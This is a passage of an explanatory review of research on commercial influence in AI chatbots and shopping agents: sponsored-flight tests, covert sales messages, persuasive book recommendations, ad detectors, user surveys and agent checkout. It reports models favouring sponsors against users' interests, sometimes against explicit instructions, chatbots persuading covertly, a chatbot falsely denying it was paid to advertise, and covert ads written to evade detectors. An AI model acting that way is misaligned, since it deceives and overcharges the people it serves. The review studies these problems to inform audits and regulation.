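| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The figures show how often the models recommended the sponsored option. With the last request, the rate for the open models stayed between 1% and 2% under all three judges, so the fall is real. However, the title *Just Ask for a Table* overstates the table's effect. The most effective request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone cut the rate to 2.4% in the open models. Nobody tested a request for a table with no rule about price.

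In the original task, the customer never said that price mattered, so the model was left to rely on the operator's preference. A clear rule from the customer makes this less likely. Such a rule works well for flights, where the model already has both prices. It would work less well for a mattress, because a table of products can't show which is "the best one for my back", or when the operator has left the cheaper product off the list.

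The researchers recommend teaching people such habits, and they expect comparison sites to limit how much a sponsored assistant can overcharge. They accept that neither would help someone who needs money today and asks a chatbot what to do.

### Steering through the sales message

A commission could lead a chatbot to promote a product more strongly, even if it doesn't change which product the chatbot recommends. *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) describes an audit built to measure this. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B, plays a travel agent with instructions to maximise commission and writes a message recommending a package. A second model plays the traveller, reads the message and rates its impression of the package. A fixed formula then determines whether the traveller accepts. The audit repeats the process with a bare factual message about the same package and compares the decisions.

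The formula adds the effect of the message to the difference between the package's value and its price:

message effect = budget × (0.03 × fit + 0.015 × trust − 0.025 × risk + 0.01 × urgency)

The four ratings describe how well the package seems to fit the traveller, how trustworthy and risky it seems, and how urgent the decision feels. The effect on how much the package seems worth cannot exceed 5% of the budget. If a traveller with $2,000 to spend is $20 short of accepting, and the sales message raises the fit rating by 0.5, the package seems worth $30 more and the traveller accepts.

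Among 143 pairs, 12 travellers played by a Qwen model accepted only after the sales message and one accepted only after the factual message, a difference of 7.69 percentage points. When a Llama model played the travellers, the difference was 3.5 points and was not statistically significant until Liu enlarged the sample.

Unlike the flight task, this audit compares behaviour with and without the commercial message. But Liu chose travellers who were close to accepting and whose decision a small push could change, so 7.69% is not the share of all customers whom a sales message would sway. The factual message was also very plain and stated the commission rate, so any friendly message might have done better, even one from an agent with no commission to earn. The travellers were simulated, and Liu says the audit is not direct evidence about real customers.

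An auditor could still use the same design on a real travel site. Replacing the factual message with one from an agent instructed to serve the traveller would isolate the effect of the commission much better.

### Newer models

Developers have replaced the leading models that Wu and colleagues tested. OpenAI, for example, has moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-6.2. No published study appears to have repeated the flight task on the current models, so the percentages describe an earlier generation of models.

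Whether newer models are more loyal to users depends on the model family. Larger and later models did better in the Claude and Gemini families, slightly better in the GPT family, and worse in the Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families. The highest rate in the replication came from a Qwen model released in 2026.

The closest test of a recent model looked at the questions a shopping assistant asks before recommending a product. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) used GPT-6 Sol to write one question for a simulated buyer. A separate program then used the buyer's answer to recommend a product, with no information about who the sponsor was.

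One of Li's examples could describe a sponsor that makes very comfortable headphones and a rival whose pair is better in another respect. Both pairs have the same battery life. The assistant asks whether comfort or battery life matters more. A buyer who cares most about the rival's strength can truthfully answer "comfort", and the assistant then recommends the sponsor's pair. On Li's scale, that buyer gets a product worth 0.525 instead of 0.760, even though every statement in the conversation is true and the recommendation follows from the buyer's answer.

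Across 40 cases, the program chose the sponsored product 40% of the time after neutral questions. The rate stayed at 40% when the prompt mentioned that the platform would benefit from a sale and asked GPT-6 Sol to stay helpful. It rose to 70% only when the prompt told the model to leave out the rival's main strength. The switch made the buyer worse off in 12 cases and better off in none.

The result for the mild instruction is encouraging, but it doesn't show that newer models are free of the problem Wu and colleagues found. GPT-6 Sol chose the question but not the product, and the cases all followed one simple pattern with invented preferences. Li does show that an operator can steer a purchase without interfering with the recommendation itself, and an audit of final answers would miss that kind of influence.

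An agent can also encounter sponsorship in the shop it visits. *CAVEAT* (2026) studies this using interactive test environments that include platforms' incentives, which can affect features such as sponsored placement. The researchers can verify which outcome in these environments is best for the user. A system prompt that tells the agent to be loyal to the user does not remove pressure that comes from the shop's own pages.

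### Whether the model or the operator is at fault

View from the Wing also objects that the models in the flight experiment were following instructions, because the operator had asked for sponsored flights. People expect a shop assistant to show them what the shop wants to sell, and businesses could hardly use a model that ignored their reasonable preferences. On this view, the fault lies with the company that wrote the prompt.

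Wu and colleagues partly agree. They want websites held responsible for their chatbots, along with the developers of the models, because most of the models could be steered to favour the customer. This fits the simplest cases. An airline does nothing wrong when its own chatbot recommends its flights, but a site that claims to be a neutral adviser and secretly ranks by commission misleads its customers, whichever model it uses.

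But in some tests, models favoured the sponsor against their instructions. The loan prompt asked for promotion only when it would benefit the user, and most models promoted the lenders to people whom the loans would probably harm. In another test, the researchers added an instruction to act only in the customer's best interests. Most models then chose the sponsored flight less often, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often chose it more than 90% of the time. An operator who wrote that instruction in good faith would have got the opposite result. Failures like these come from the model, so the developer that trained it is responsible for them.

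Claude's refusal to promote the lenders shows that a developer can set a limit that a sponsorship prompt does not override. Developers could similarly train models to say when a recommendation comes from a sponsor. An operator could still favour its partners, but its customers would then know about it.

In practice, blame is harder to divide because each company can blame the next. *AI Agents are not ready* points out that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an agent does, while American agency law assumes one person acting for another. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that agents may put developers' and deployers' interests ahead of users', and that there is no standard way to disclose such conflicts. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) places a duty of loyalty on the developer and proposes separating the teams that pursue engagement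 from those that train and evaluate the model.

*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues for another solution, in which a general assistant stays neutral between brands and merchants who want to sell use a separate agent with a clearly disclosed commercial role. OpenAI's Sponsored Agents follow roughly this plan. Wadi and Ma's *Whom Do AI Agents Work For?* (2026), which Li cites, gives the plan some support. They varied whom a shopping agent worked for and linked sponsorship bias to the agent's assigned role.

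Fault is easier to assign with ChatGPT, because OpenAI both trains the model and writes its system prompt. If OpenAI ever used that prompt to put sponsorship into ChatGPT's answers, it would have no separate operator to blame.

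## Whether people notice commercial influence and trust the chatbot less

Altman's argument that competition keeps ChatGPT honest holds only if users notice when a chatbot is selling to them, mind it, and leave in large enough numbers. Researchers have tested fairly well whether users notice, using chatbots they built or instructed for the purpose. There is less evidence on whether users mind, and almost none on whether they leave.

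### Advertisements woven into answers

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot that works advertisements into its own answers, which ChatGPT does not do. They described it in *GenAI Advertising*, later published as *Ads That Talk Back*. The system sorts each request into one of 576 topics, randomly picks one of ten products for that topic, and instructs the model to mention it. It also guesses the user's age, job and personality from the chat to tailor the advertisement.

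The 179 participants thought they were assessing the chatbot's personality. They spent about half an hour on tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. The researchers split them into six groups of about 30. Three groups used GPT-3.5 and three used the stronger GPT-4o. For each model, one group got no advertisements, one got unlabelled advertisements, and one got advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link in the corner of the answer.

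Between 67% and 88% of the people in the advertising groups noticed products or brands, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant saw Coursera and LinkedIn mentioned and assumed the chatbot chose them because they were popular and trustworthy. About half of the people shown an advertising label said they had not noticed it, and no more than four clicked on it. Only 58 people were in the labelled groups, so the true share who would miss such a label could be from about 37% to 63%.

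With GPT-4o, people who got unlabelled advertisements rated the chatbot as more helpful and credible than people who got none. Some thought the product links were references. Labelling the advertisements lowered the ratings, but the chatbot was still rated more helpful and credible than the version without advertisements. Groups of 30 are too small to establish modest differences, but these ratings show no sign that unlabelled advertising reduced trust in the chatbot.

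The advertisements sometimes made the chatbot's work worse. One applicant found it inappropriate that their cover letter included a sentence about making classroom materials in Canva, a design program. About 18 participants questioned the chatbot about the advertising. One asked whether it was being paid to advertise, was told no, and later complained, "It LIED to me." Asking the chatbot directly is therefore not a reliable way for suspicious users to check for advertising.

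Tang and colleagues put an advertisement in every answer that was remotely relevant to the product. Commercial influence would be harder to notice if a company advertised less often. But someone who uses a chatbot for months has more chances to notice a pattern than someone who uses it for half an hour.

### Choosing a book with a persuasive chatbot

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026) measured what people chose as well as what they thought. In two experiments, 2,012 American e-book readers each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 titles and expected to receive it. The system randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so about 20% of readers would have picked a sponsored one by chance. Some readers used a search page and others used a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

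| What the reader used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described all books neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

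Each reader's detection score is the share of the books they named as promoted that were sponsored. Readers who noticed no bias score zero.

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The rate more than doubled when the chatbot was instructed to persuade, and this held for all five models. The chatbot wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. It also attached doubts and warnings to the other books or described them flatly, and conversations where it did this more were the most likely to end with a sponsored choice. Salvi and colleagues did not control these tactics, so they cannot be sure that the tactics caused the choices. But the tactics may help explain why so few people noticed, since a lukewarm sentence about a rival book sounds more candid than gushing praise, which readers can discount.

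Only 22% of readers who faced open persuasion reported any bias, close to the one in five assumed in the earlier example of when steering is profitable. Those who did were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting.

Hiding the persuasion made it harder to catch but also less effective. The published scores imply that about 10% of readers reported bias even when the chatbot described every book neutrally. Above that baseline, open persuasion produced about 34 extra sponsored choices per 100 readers and made about 13 extra readers suspicious. Hidden persuasion produced about 14 extra choices and made about 5 extra readers suspicious. These figures are rough, but both methods made nearly the same number of readers suspicious per extra sponsored choice. A company worried about its reputation would therefore gain little from hiding the persuasion, unless it cared more about the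 total number of suspicious users than the number per sponsored choice.

The readers were not spending their own money, and many would presumably compare the alternatives more carefully before buying a laptop or taking out a loan. The 61% is therefore good evidence that chatbots can steer low-stakes choices, but weaker evidence that they can steer expensive ones.

### What a label has to tell people

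The rate of sponsored choices was 5.7 percentage points lower with "Sponsored" labels, a difference that was not statistically significant. Labels may still have an effect, because the published margins of error are compatible with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about one. Salvi and colleagues also ran the labelled version two weeks after the unlabelled one, with different participants, so the comparison is less reliable than one within a single experiment. Even a 12-point fall would leave the rate near 49%, far above the 27% for neutral descriptions.

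To reduce a chatbot's influence, a label may need to explain what the chatbot is trying to do. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a government policy. With no label, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale. A prominent label saying that the content came from AI did not reduce the effect. Support rose by 13.1 points, although nearly everyone remembered the label. When participants also saw the chatbot's actual instructions, including the instruction to conceal its goal, support rose by only 6.3 points.

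Almost all participants already knew they were talking to an AI, so the plain label gave them no new information. A "Sponsored" label does give shoppers information about the product, but it doesn't disclose that the chatbot has instructions to talk down the rest. A shop could instead display, "We have told this assistant to persuade you to choose the marked books." Nobody appears to have tested such a notice on shoppers. People may resist political persuasion more than a book recommendation, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr expect the notice's effect could fade as users get used to it. Companies would also have to disclose their instructions truthfully.

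### Software that looks for hidden advertisements

Software might catch advertisements that people miss in a chatbot's answers. Ordinary ad blockers look for known web addresses or parts of a page that carry advertising, so they can't detect an advertisement that is a sentence in the answer. A detector for these has to analyze the wording.

Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, trained several kinds of detector on answers from AI search engines, including some answers into which language models had inserted advertisements. Sentence classifiers judge whether one of two neighbouring sentences follows naturally from the other. Token classifiers label each word fragment as part of a product name, an advertiser's name, other advertising text, or none of these. The simplest detectors use the words in each sentence and need much less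 computing power.

The researchers then tried to evade detection, as advertisers might. With newer models, they wrote covert advertisements that gave practical reasons for choosing a product without openly promoting it. The table shows the share of these advertisements that three of the detectors caught.

| Detector | Original advertisements | Covert advertisements with practical reasons, from newer models |
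|---|---|---|
| Best token classifier (ModernBERT) | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Small sentence classifier (MiniLM) | 93.8% | 62.7% |
| Random forest, a simple vocabulary-based method | 91.4% | 43.0% |

The detectors that would run most easily on a phone were the ones advertisers could evade. The best detector still worked very well, but false alarms could make it hard to use. Its published scores imply about 10 false alarms among 4,316 answers without advertisements, or roughly 2 per 1,000. Nearly a third of the answers in the test contained an advertisement, so false alarms were a small share of all alarms. If only one answer in 1,000 contained an advertisement, about two out of three alarms would be false.

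The test advertisements were all artificial pieces of text added to finished answers. But in the book experiment, much of the persuasive chatbot's bias lay in what it wrote about the unsponsored books, so a detector that searches for a promoted product could miss it entirely. In Adblock Plus' *Ads inside AI*, Ines Zelch, one of the researchers, points to an even harder case: slow influence that names no product, like the preference shaping Qiu and Mei describe.

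### What people say about advertising in chatbots

In surveys, many people say they dislike advertising in AI products, though the answers depend on the question, and some of the organisations running the surveys have an interest in the result. In the February 2026 Consumer Tracker, a survey by the market research firm Ipsos, 63% of American adults said that advertisements in AI search results would make them trust those results less, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows* (2026).

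In a Harris Poll of 2,066 American adults in May, 72% said they were at least somewhat concerned about chatbots using their conversations to target advertisements. The company eyeo, which makes the ad blocker Adblock Plus, paid for the survey and benefits if people worry about this. Because the question also concerned privacy, the result does not show that 72% object to advertisements chosen without personal data.

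In a smaller eyeo survey, run by Pollfish, 150 adults described their reaction in their own words. Annoyance or intrusion came up in 17% of replies, resignation in 14%, and trust in the answers in only 7%. People evidently express distrust much more often when a survey question mentions it than when they have to raise it themselves.

In the research firm Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* (2026), 83% of 409 users in the United States, Britain and Canada said they would keep using free versions that carried advertisements, and 6% said they would switch to a paid plan. Forrester used its own panel, did not weight the answers to represent the population, and sells advice to companies that are deciding whether to advertise in ChatGPT. It ran the poll from 6 to 9 February, when most respondents had never seen such advertisements and could only predict their reaction.

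The Ipsos and Forrester results are compatible, since people often keep using things they distrust. A little distrust may be useful if it leads someone to check a recommendation before paying, but the company loses little from it.

### What people prefer in tests

People respond less negatively when researchers offer them a choice of how to pay. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that free users preferred a version with advertising, while people who already paid preferred a subscription. This supports OpenAI's view that free and paying users want different things.

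In *LLMAdBench*, Ai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested where people prefer to see an advertisement. They took 258 conversations, each with a finished answer and a matching advertisement, and placed the advertisement in each of four positions. Readers compared two versions at a time, with and without a "Sponsored" label, and gave 18,576 judgments on qualities such as smoothness, trustworthiness and overall preference.

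The researchers turned the overall preferences into a score for each position, with the four scores adding up to 1:

| Position of the advertisement | Without a label | With a label |
|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| Early in the answer | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Late in the answer | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| After the answer | 0.28 | 0.36 |

Ignoring ties, the chance that a reader prefers one position to another is that position's score divided by the sum of both scores. Without a label, readers would choose the late position over the end about 56% of the time (0.35 ÷ 0.63). With a label, they would choose the end about 59% of the time (0.36 ÷ 0.61).

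The result for labelled advertisements favours OpenAI's usual layout, which puts a marked advertisement below the answer. Readers also said they would be most likely to click on an advertisement there, so a company that labels its advertisements can please both users and advertisers with this layout. However, the readers only said what they would do and did not click on anything.

The unlabelled result is more worrying. Readers who were not told about the sponsorship preferred the advertisement inside the answer, and participants in Tang and colleagues' study similarly gave high ratings to a chatbot with hidden advertising. A company that dropped the labels and then adjusted its design to raise user ratings could end up with advertisements that are harder to recognise. High ratings are therefore poor evidence that users have nothing to object to.

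Ai and colleagues did not test a version without advertisements, so their results cannot show how much people would prefer one. The book experiment better shows how people react to finding out about commercial influence. Salvi and colleagues offered readers $1 in place of their book, and about a third kept the book, whether or not the chatbot had tried to persuade them. After the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share keeping their book fell by about five points in the persuasion groups, meaning that roughly one in seven of those who had kept their book changed their mind. There was no significant change among people who had used the search page. People minded more when a chatbot had steered them, but most stood by their choice. The sponsored books were chosen at random, so most readers had probably not ended up with a worse book. Someone who had overpaid for a flight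 might react more strongly.

### What OpenAI's own measures show

OpenAI said in March that consumer trust had not changed, but this was only six weeks after the first advertisements, when few people were seeing them. PPC Land's *ChatGPT ads hit $100M in six weeks* noted that fewer users saw advertisements than were eligible to, and took this as a sign that the company was holding back. By September, advertisements appeared in 47% of video gaming chats in data on American desktop users, according to *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026). The March result may no longer hold at that level of exposure.

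OpenAI also said in June that users were dismissing advertisements half as often as in February, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI says ChatGPT users are dismissing ads 50% less often since February* (2026). The company sees this as a sign that the advertisements have become more relevant. But, as with the low dismissal rate in March, users may just be ignoring the advertisements, and those who disliked them most may have turned them off or stopped using ChatGPT. OpenAI could tell these explanations apart by following the same users over time.

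Some people avoid advertisements without leaving ChatGPT. Adblock Plus and its sister product AdBlock blocked about 25 million ChatGPT advertisements between 30 April and 17 August 2026. Many users had probably installed the software to block advertisements elsewhere, so the count is weak evidence of what they think of ChatGPT.

A better measure would be the share of free users who turn off advertisements and accept lower limits in exchange, but OpenAI has not published how many do. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT will let you ditch ads for free*, a reviewer who tested the option was "not sure it's worth it".

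### Whether people leave

There is no good public data on whether advertising has driven people away from ChatGPT. Its weekly audience grew from about 900 million in February to 1.2 billion by December, so there was no mass departure, but it might have grown faster without advertising.

The best data on switching covers people who pay. Mark Egan and three other economists studied American card payments to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI up to April 2026. *Paid AI customers switch providers as new models appear* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports their estimate that 20% to 45% of a provider's subscribers were still paying a year later. Switching rose around major model releases. Data from PNC, an American bank, suggests more loyalty, and CBS News' *Here's who is spending money on AI subscriptions* reports that subscriptions are "getting stickier". Both can be true if loyalty is improving from a low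 level.

This suggests that leaving a chatbot is fairly easy, which helps Altman's case. But the subscribers seem to have switched to get better models, and most people who see advertisements do not appear in card records. A free user has no payment to cancel and can start using a rival without giving up ChatGPT. The data also ends less than three months after advertising began.

Claude's growth started too early to be good evidence that people left ChatGPT because of advertising. The New Consumer (2026) dates the upturn in consumer spending on Claude to around the end of 2025, before OpenAI announced its advertising test and before Anthropic ran its Super Bowl campaign. The campaign may have added to the growth. Claude's number of paying consumers rose by about 75% between January and June 2026, a period that included the campaign, according to the card data behind The Next Web's *Claude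 is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Forrester also cites an analysis of social media in which Anthropic's advertisements got a warmer response than OpenAI's.

OpenAI could settle the question by withholding advertisements from a random group of eligible free users for six months, leaving everything else the same, and comparing how many people in each group were still using ChatGPT. If 80% stayed without advertisements and 79.5% stayed with them, about 100,000 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Among the 1.1 billion people who don't subscribe, that half a percentage point would be more than 5 million people.

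Outsiders could run a weaker test. Advertising reached different countries at different times, so researchers with data on app use could compare how use changed in countries where ads had just arrived with how it changed over the same period in countries still without them. Because new models usually appear in many countries at once, this comparison would help separate their effect from that of advertising. Researchers would also need to count visits to rival chatbots, because someone might keep using ChatGPT for homework but start asking Claude what to buy.

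Both methods would measure how people respond to labelled advertisements below the answer, so neither could predict how many people would leave if they learned that a company had paid to change the answer itself.

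## Shopping and buying inside the chat

An advertisement in ChatGPT links to a shop, where the user buys the product. With in-chat checkout, the user pays without leaving the conversation. A shopping agent can also search for products, compare them and place the order. Both let a chatbot company earn money from the sale itself, which gives it different reasons to favour one product over another.

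### How a purchase works

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout on 29 September 2025. Americans on the Free, Plus and Pro plans could buy one item at a time from American sellers on Etsy, and OpenAI said that over a million shops using Shopify's software would follow. It also published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, a shared format for the messages that a chatbot and a shop exchange during a sale, which it had developed with the payment company Stripe. According to OpenAI's *Buy it in ChatGPT* (2025), someone buying a desk lamp would go through these steps:

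1. ChatGPT finds lamps from across the web, with details such as price and availability.
2. It ranks the lamps by relevance to the request. If several shops sell the same lamp, it ranks the shops too.
3. The user taps "Buy" and confirms the order, delivery and payment details.
4. ChatGPT sends the shop the order and a payment token, a code that stands in for the card number.
5. The shop accepts or declines the order, takes payment through its usual provider and sends the lamp.
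6. The shop pays OpenAI a small fee. OpenAI said this did not raise the user's price.

OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* limits each payment token to one purchase, a maximum amount and an expiry date. If a user approves $80 for a lamp, the shop can't use the token to take $95 or to charge again next month. The shop remains the seller, so it handles refunds.

OpenAI said that items with Instant Checkout were "not preferred in product results", but that ChatGPT considered whether merchants had it enabled when ranking those that sold the same product. Both statements can be true, since the first is about which products ChatGPT shows and the second is about the order of merchants for a given product. But a merchant could still move up that list by joining Instant Checkout, and merchants paid OpenAI for sales made through it. OpenAI's reason was that an easy checkout improves the user's experience,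 which is fair, but it did not say how much weight Instant Checkout had against a lower price elsewhere.

### Why OpenAI dropped Instant Checkout

OpenAI removed Instant Checkout on 4 March 2026, according to Forrester's *Power Couple OpenAI + Amazon May Have Just Won Consumer Agentic Commerce*. In a statement quoted in Retail Gazette's *OpenAI pivots ChatGPT shopping strategy after Instant Checkout underwhelms* (2026), the company said the first version had not been flexible enough. Merchants would use their own checkouts while OpenAI worked on helping people find products.

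Only about 12 of Shopify's millions of merchants went live, according to EcomCrew's *OpenAI Pulls Back on ChatGPT Instant Checkout*, and OpenAI never built a system for collecting state sales taxes. Retail Gazette also mentions trouble keeping product data accurate, selling several items at once and integrating loyalty schemes.

Few shoppers bought anything either. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the buy button's conversion rate (the share of shoppers who went on to buy) was below 1%, compared with an industry average of 3–4%. The comparison may be a little unfair, because people often ask a chatbot about a product long before they are ready to buy it.

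OpenAI never published its fee, but Altman had once suggested 2%. At that rate, if 10 out of 1,000 shoppers each spent $50, OpenAI would earn $10. Its first advertisers paid $60 for 1,000 views. To earn that much from commission, OpenAI would need those 10 shoppers to spend an average of $300 each.

People buy things after using ChatGPT, but on the shops' own sites. Qiu and Mei cite a 12-month analysis of 973 shopping websites in which visitors from unpaid ChatGPT links were more likely to buy than visitors from paid social media, and brought in more revenue per visit. This is a weak comparison, since people scrolling through social media were mostly not looking for a product. Still, the finding fits OpenAI's decision to keep product search in ChatGPT and leave payment to the shops.

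OpenAI then asked retailers to build apps inside ChatGPT. In March, Instacart's was the only one that let people pay within it, according to Shopifreaks. Shopify declined to build one. Instead, it lets its merchants sell through ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini using its own checkout, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Retreats From In‑Chat Checkout*.

Google had already divided the work in a similar way. Under its Universal Commerce Protocol, merchants share product data with AI systems, but the sale usually goes through the merchant's own checkout, according to The Keyword. Microsoft offers Copilot Checkout. Perplexity's American users can buy from product cards and pay with PayPal or Venmo. The company says advertisers cannot pay to appear among related products.

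Amazon's "Buy for Me" feature lets shoppers buy other brands' products without leaving the Amazon app. According to CBS News, the shopper confirms the details on an Amazon checkout page, and Amazon then buys the product from the brand's website for them.

### What a commission rewards

A company that earns commissions is paid only when someone buys, so it has less reason than a company paid per click to send people to products they will reject. As with advertising, the company earns nothing by telling someone that their old lamp only needs a new bulb.

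A commission also rises with the price, as in Altman's example of hotel rooms. But between similar products, the company would usually gain more by favouring shops that pay a commission over those that do not.

Suppose two shops sell the same lamp for $100 on the same terms. Shop A pays the chatbot company 2%, and Shop B pays nothing. Of 1,000 people who ask about lamps, 30 buy from whichever shop comes first and 10 from the other.

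| | Shop A listed first | Shop B listed first |
|---|---|---|
| Lamps sold by A | 30 | 10 |
| Lamps sold by B | 10 | 30 |
| Commission | $60 | $20 |

The company earns $40 more by listing A first. Buyers lose nothing, because the lamps and prices are the same.

If B cuts its price to $95, the company still earns $40 more by listing A first, but 20 more people overpay by $5 each, or $100 in total. Buyers lose $2.50 for every extra dollar the company earns.

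If both shops paid 2%, the company would earn $79 with A first and $77 with B first. It would gain only $2 by putting the more expensive shop first, down from $40. Charging every shop the same rate therefore removes most of the company's conflict of interest in ranking shops with similar prices. This works only if nearly every shop takes part, and Instant Checkout never came close to that level of participation.

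### Agents that buy for the user

OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November 2026 with ChatGPT Wallet, which lets agents called dots buy things for American subscribers to the Pro plan. According to *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (Constantin, 2026), the user first stores a card in the wallet. When a dot is ready to buy something, the screen shows the dot's choice, the full cost and the card to be charged, and the user approves the purchase with a fingerprint, face scan or similar check. The card network issues a token with its own number, security code and expiry date, so neither the shop nor the dot sees the real card details. OpenAI takes no cut of these purchases for now.

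Meta launched a rival agent, Muse, in September 2026. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), it runs on its own computer in the cloud, alongside a separate agent called Sentinel. Sentinel must approve everything Muse does on the internet, and it asks the user for permission when necessary. Muse can use stored passwords and cards without seeing them, and the user can review a record of everything it has done. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) reports that every purchase in Britain needs separate approval, even if the user has already connected the shop and saved a card.

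These approvals may not last. OpenAI expects people eventually to let their agents handle purchases entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time periods. According to Fortune (2026), Visa expects people to approve most agent purchases individually only at first. Meta executives acknowledged that people who have to approve every small action may start doing so by reflex, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026).

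Approval protects users from purchases they never wanted, but much less from poor choices. In Wallet, the user reviews the chosen lamp and its price, but would have to repeat the search themselves to find out whether the agent passed over a cheaper one.

*Preference Is Not Permission* (2026) tests a way to decide when a shopping agent should ask for confirmation before buying. The researchers tell the agent that the user wants it to complete the purchase and dislikes interruptions. A cheaper model receives only the shopper's stated concern and the product information, and judges whether they justify buying. If they do not, the agent must stop and ask for confirmation. The checking model is not given the instruction to finish the purchase, so that instruction cannot affect its judgment. A developer could withhold information about commissions from the checking model in the same way.

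Some sellers block AI agents. Muse can pay at Shopify stores through Shop Pay, but Amazon blocks it from its shop (Albu, 2026, *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI*). United Airlines said in November that it would stop agents from booking tickets. OpenAI also warns that some websites may block agents by accident and that fraud checks may reject genuine purchases. An agent blocked by Amazon can therefore recommend the best lamp it found but miss a cheaper one at the country's largest online shop.

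### How well agents choose

A good shopping agent could save people a lot of work. Looking at 30 lamps for two minutes each takes a person an hour, and they may have forgotten the first lamp by the end. An agent can compare all 30 against the same budget and requirements, and check small shops the person would never have visited.

Microsoft researchers tested this idea in 2025 with Magentic Marketplace, a simulated market in which agents acting for customers dealt with agents acting for businesses. With ideal search results, the leading models came close to the best possible outcome. They did much worse as the market grew, and all of them tended to accept the first offer. Replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality.

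In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop to study more closely how AI agents choose a product. The shop showed eight products in two rows of four, and agents running on Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had to pick one for a typical person. The products came from eight categories, from toothpaste to washing machines.

When the prompt set a budget, colour or brand, the agents almost always followed it. They were less reliable when the prompt set no such rule and the products differed in only one respect. GPT-4.1 failed to choose a slightly cheaper but otherwise identical product about 9% of the time. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, Claude Sonnet 4 failed to choose it 28.7% of the time. These mistakes did the buyer little harm, and they became rarer as the differences grew.

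To measure what else affected the choice, Allouah and colleagues created 500 scenarios per category. In each, they shuffled the products, assigned labels at random and varied the prices, ratings and numbers of reviews. They then gave every product *j* a score, *U*ⱼ, that added up the effects of these features, and estimated the effects that best explained the agents' choices:

chance of choosing *j* = exp(*U*ⱼ) ÷ sum of exp(*U*) over all eight products

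The table starts with a product in the bottom row that an agent would choose 10% of the time and shows how that chance changes if everything else stays the same. The first three rows are published figures, and the last two follow from the published estimates.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a "Sponsored" label | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| Add an "Overall Pick" label | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
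| Raise the rating by 0.1 stars | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |
| Move to the top row | 27.4% | 24.0% | 13.5% |
| Move to the top row and add a "Sponsored" label | 24.8% | 19.8% | 10.8% |

All three models were less likely to choose a product labelled as sponsored. However, advertisers usually pay for a better position, and the label comes with it. With Claude Sonnet 4, an advertisement that moved a product to the top row would more than double its chance of selection, despite the label.

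For Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1, moving a product up one row offset the effect of roughly doubling its price. Allouah and colleagues had shuffled the positions, so the products in the top row were no better than those in the bottom row. In a real shop, a high position may be a sign of quality, so an agent that takes it into account is not always making a mistake. People also favour the top of the page, but the researchers did not test human shoppers, so their results can't show whether an agent chooses better or worse than its user would.

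Telling the agents to ignore position barely helped. Their preference for certain positions also remained when they read a plain text list, much like the data that shops send to chatbots, instead of a web page. Telling them to prioritise price worked better, making them more sensitive to price and weakening the effect of the "Overall Pick" label, though position still mattered. Similarly, Maier and colleagues found with sponsored flights that a clear rule from the customer made the model less able to favour anyone else.

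The models also differed in what they chose. GPT-4.1 strongly favoured the first column, while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top row. A user could therefore get a different product after an update, even if nothing in the shop had changed.

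Sellers can take advantage of a buying agent's habits. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features, and ran 200 trials before the change and 200 after it. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no clear effect, but the average gain was between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points of market share, depending on the buying model. One phone cover gained 23.6 points with Gemini. A clearer description can help buyers, but the cover had not changed, and other sellers lost those sales.

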